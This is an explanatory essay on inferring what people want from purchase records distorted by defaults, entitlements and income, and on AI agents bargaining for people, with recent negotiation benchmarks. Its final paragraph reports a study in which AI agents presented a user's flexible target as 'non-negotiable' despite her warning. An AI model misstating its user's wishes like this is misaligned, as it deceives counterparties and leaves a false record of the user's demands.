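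Assume that a default sometimes pulls people towards it but never pushes anyone away. Then the 40% who join when the box is empty would also have joined if it had been ticked, and the 20% who untick the box would also have left an empty one alone. So 60% of customers choose the same way under both defaults. Two thirds of those prefer to join. In general, if J₀ is the share who join when they must opt in and J₁ is the share who join when they must opt out,

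share of consistent choosers who prefer joining = J₀ / (J₀ + 1 − J₁).

The other 40% of customers do whatever the form suggests. If each of them has a stable preference that the default conceals, then between 40% and 80% of all customers prefer to join, depending on how many of these people want the plan. But some of them may have no preference, in which case there is no true figure in that range for the developer to find.

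The assumption that nobody reacts against a default matters a lot. Suppose 20% of customers distrust the shop, so they join when the box is empty but untick it when the shop has ticked it. Another 20% always join, and 60% follow the default. The shop would still see 40% join with an empty box and 80% with a ticked one, but only the 20% who always join would have shown that they want the plan. The share who actually want it could be anything from 20% to 100%.

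Goldin and Reck also assume that people who choose the same way under both defaults choose what they prefer. This would be wrong for a customer who turns the plan down under either default because she gives too much weight to a fee due today. Their method removes only the error that the default causes.

They applied it to the pension plan that Madrian and Shea had studied, and found that about 63% of employees would have chosen the same way whichever default they faced. Of those, 77.7% preferred to enrol. The share of all employees who preferred to enrol lies between the enrolment rates under the two defaults, 49.1% and 85.9%. If some employees might react against a default, the share could be anywhere above 35%.

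To get a single figure for the share of employees who prefer to enrol, an analyst has to know why people follow defaults. Goldin and Reck first assumed that employees who followed the default wanted the same things as other employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, which implied that about 71% of the followers and 75% of the whole workforce preferred to enrol. They then assumed that people follow the default when the choice makes little difference to them, and the figures fell to 56% and 69%. An analyst can't tell from enrolment records alone which assumption is right.

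The supermarket could learn more by testing a simpler form on some customers. Suppose 45% of them join when the box is empty and 70% join when it is ticked. The share who choose consistently then rises from 60% to 75%. The additional 15% is made up of 5% who join and 10% who decline, so a third of these new consistent choosers want the plan, compared with two thirds of those who chose consistently before. This gives the developer good reason to doubt that the customers who still follow the default want the plan as much as other customers do. The inference assumes that the simpler form changes how people choose without making the plan itself more attractive.

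All these results concern groups. Half of the customers who left the box ticked would have joined anyway, but the assistant can't tell from the form whether a given customer is one of them.

Legal rights are harder to correct for than pre-ticked boxes. Under Goldin and Reck's approach, an analyst can treat a person's starting point as a frame, like a default, only if it doesn't affect which outcome she prefers. But a driver who starts with a full right to sue may value it more because she already has it. If so, drivers in the two states have different preferences, and subtracting the effect of the default would remove part of a real preference. A valuable right also makes its holder richer, so people with and without it aren't choosing between the same outcomes.

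### When a person's choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) handle defaults more cautiously in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. An analyst should follow her choices where they agree and accept the ambiguity where they don't. If the supermarket could watch each customer fill in both forms, this rule would rank joining above not joining for 40% of them, rank not joining above joining for 20%, and give no ranking for the other 40%.

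Goldin and Reck object that an analyst usually sees each person under only one default, so can't tell whose choices conflict, and that the rule gives no information about the people whom the default influences most. Their own method needs less data about each person but stronger assumptions. They want to recover preferences that exist apart from choices, while Bernheim and Rangel take guidance from choices because they are choices, whether or not they reflect anything else. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking therefore describes a pattern of choice.

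The cautious rule seems better for an assistant that serves one customer at a time. If a customer's choices conflict, the assistant can ask her what she wants, and an estimate that 69% or 75% of people like her want the plan is a poor substitute for her answer. The estimate is more useful to a supermarket that has to pick one default for everybody.

Before applying the rule, an analyst has to separate the features of an option from the conditions in which someone chooses it. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if another person made the decision for the chooser. A red car would still be red, so its colour is a feature of the option. The moment of choice is a condition, because it would no longer matter in the same way if somebody else chose. A ticked box is also only a condition by this test.

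It is less clear whether ownership is part of the outcome. Someone who loses a right may feel the loss no matter who made the decision, which suggests that the loss is part of the outcome. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will answer this question differently, and say that their framework at least shows where they disagree. But a developer needs to have answered it before judging whether an entitlement has distorted a choice.

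### Asking where purchases are silent

The developer could ask the villagers whether they would like fresh fish. Asking is the only one of the four corrections that can produce evidence about an option nobody has had.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives two reasons an AI agent may fail to learn what a person wants. People can't fully state their preferences (nobody could rank every product in a supermarket), and the agent may misunderstand what they do state. The difficulty grows with the number of things a person cares about. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one may care about schools, safety, light, commuting time and many other things.

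An agent can help by pointing out patterns in a person's choices. In one example, a home-buying assistant notices that a buyer keeps choosing houses near parks and with large windows, and asks whether green space and natural light matter to her. In the supermarket case, though, the patterns come from the same purchases that needed correcting. If an assistant noticed that a customer bought cheap loaves and asked whether she liked plain bread, she might say yes just to be polite. A better question would be which loaf she would choose if they all cost the same. The shop could check such answers by sending a few customers a free loaf of their choice.

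Customers also need a reason to be honest. Shahidi and colleagues expect that firms could set personal prices using detailed knowledge of what each customer wants, and that consumers' agents may withhold information to avoid this. A customer who tells the supermarket's own assistant that she would pay £8 for a £5 delivery may soon see a higher price. She has less to fear from using her own agent, but Shahidi and colleagues warn that platforms might restrict such agents' access.

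A customer's answer, even an honest one, depends on whether a shop asks how much she would pay for evening delivery or how large a discount she would want for giving it up.

### Every correction assumes a baseline

Purchase records can't be corrected to show what people would buy without any entitlements, because every purchase requires a buyer with a right to spend the money and a seller with a right to the goods. A developer could predict what customers would buy if their incomes were equal, but this replaces the present distribution of income with an equal one, and the developer needs a moral reason for preferring the equal one.

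*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes a similar point about the weights that a competitive market gives to people's utility, as in Negishi's result. Any other weights a society might choose would result from some other starting distribution, and the theory doesn't recommend one distribution over another. The paper concludes that a coherent measure of social welfare can't come from individuals' assessments of their own utility alone, because people must also decide together which values to pursue.

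The objection is weaker when an assistant spends one customer's money on her behalf. The assistant should separate her tastes from her budget, so that its suggestions change if she gets a pay rise, but it doesn't have to decide what she ought to earn. But the developer needs a baseline when one answer has to serve many people, as when the supermarket uses the records to decide which new service to offer.

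One reply is to calculate the answer under several baselines and rely on the results that stay the same. Suppose two customers have £1,000 a week between them, and each would pay a fixed share of her income for a new service. The first would pay 2% for evening delivery, 0.5% for large bags of rice and 0.25% for potted herbs. The second would pay 1%, 3% and 0.5%. The table shows the total they would pay each week for each service under three divisions of the money.

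| Incomes of the first and second customer | Evening delivery | Large bags of rice | Potted herbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| £800 and £200 | £18 | £10 | £3 |
| £500 and £500 | £15 | £17.50 | £3.75 |
| £200 and £800 | £12 | £25 | £4.50 |

Herbs come last each time, so the supermarket can rank them last without deciding who should have the money. Delivery ranks above rice only if the first customer has more than about £571 of the £1,000, so their order depends on the baseline.

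This check is useful, but the only results that hold under every baseline are those on which people already agree. Herbs come last under every division of income because both customers would pay less for them than for either of the other services. If the developer allows every possible division, including those that give one customer everything, one service will always beat another only when no customer would pay more for the other. Where people disagree, as the factory and the resident do about noise, the winner can change with the baseline.

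The developer could get more answers by considering fewer baselines. If he allowed only divisions that gave the first customer at least £600, delivery would always win. He might defend that restriction by saying that people have planned their lives around their present incomes, or reject it because the supermarket ought to treat its customers as equals. Purchase records can't settle that argument, so he should publish the baseline with the result. The calculation also relies on predicting what people would pay at incomes they have never had. This is easy in an example with fixed shares but hard with real customers.

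### Letting AI agents bargain for people

An alternative to correcting old records is to let AI agents make new bargains on people's behalf. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has a personal agent that acts on their preferences and can negotiate with millions of others at almost no cost. If a child on your street has asthma, her family's agent could ask a high price for letting a diesel truck through, and the truck's agent would either pay the residents or find another route.

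Easier bargaining would remove one distortion. Now, when a builder blocks his neighbour's light and no money changes hands, an observer can't tell whether she didn't mind or found it too much trouble to negotiate. If agents could have made a deal in a second, the lack of one would be better evidence of what each side could and would pay.

Agents might also help with hold-outs. In Krier's proposal, homeowners facing a developer would each privately enter the least they would accept, and software would turn their figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He says honesty would be each owner's best policy, but this depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept £10,000, £12,000 and £20,000, and the developer would pay up to £90,000 in total. If everyone receives the highest figure entered, the third owner can enter £30,000 and get it. Paying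 everyone the average of their true minimums, £14,000, would give her less than she would accept.

Krier would also discourage exaggeration by making people pay a regular tax on the price they claim. The tax gives a poor owner a reason to understate how much she cares about her home. At 2% a year, an owner who would refuse anything below £400,000 would owe £8,000 a year if she reported that price truthfully.

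None of this changes the rights and wealth people start with. The woman who lives beside the workshop has £2,000 in savings, so even the best negotiator couldn't offer more than that for clean air on her behalf. Krier accepts that outcomes depend on initial rights because wealth affects what people will pay. He writes that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash. He also says that agents can't remove the need for a collective decision about the starting rights.

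He proposes starting with the rights that the law already recognises and changing them through democratic politics. He would settle questions such as the character of a neighbourhood by equal votes instead of money, and he suggests public vouchers so that poor people can have agents too. However, only a transfer of money or rights would give those agents more to negotiate with. In another of his examples, a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party must make an offer to everyone who would lose access. This protects the public because they start with a right to the beach. If the billionaire owned it, the public's agents would have to make the offers.

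Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious about the benefits. They expect agents to lower the costs of searching, negotiating and writing contracts, but point out that greater efficiency doesn't determine who gains from it. Agents might also make some markets work worse, for example by flooding employers with job applications. If an agent's performance depends on how much computing power it uses, a good one could cost more when the stakes are higher, which would give rich people another advantage.

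Evidence from 2026 on whether stronger agents obtain better prices is mixed. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 AI models ran simulated businesses and haggled with suppliers. The share of the possible price range that a model kept ran from about 60% for Kimi K2.6 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.7. Accepting the supplier's first quote would have kept 50%. The choice of model affected the results more than the supplier's behaviour did, but a model's rank could shift by up to thirteen places between types of supplier.

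That result shows that the choice of agent can matter, but a more capable agent doesn't always get a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply chains, found that a more capable buyer doesn't necessarily get more for its side and that capability tends to lead to more balanced deals. When the researchers tripled the profit margin at stake, the share that OpenAI's flagship model won as buyer stayed fairly stable, while OpenAI's smaller models won a larger share. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also found no consistent link between a model's size and its success, although it tested older models such as GPT-4o. In that study, sellers with a monopoly got higher prices. An agent's bargaining position may therefore matter as much as its skill, as Hale would have expected.

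Agents can also add errors to the record. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that agents were substantially more likely to present a user's flexible preferences as fixed limits when the experiment included the user. One user told the agent that a figure was only a target and warned it not to make up a tougher limit, but the agent still told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". This tactic was almost unrelated to how good a deal the agents got, but a developer who trained the next assistant on that negotiation would be using a record of a firm demand that the user never made.
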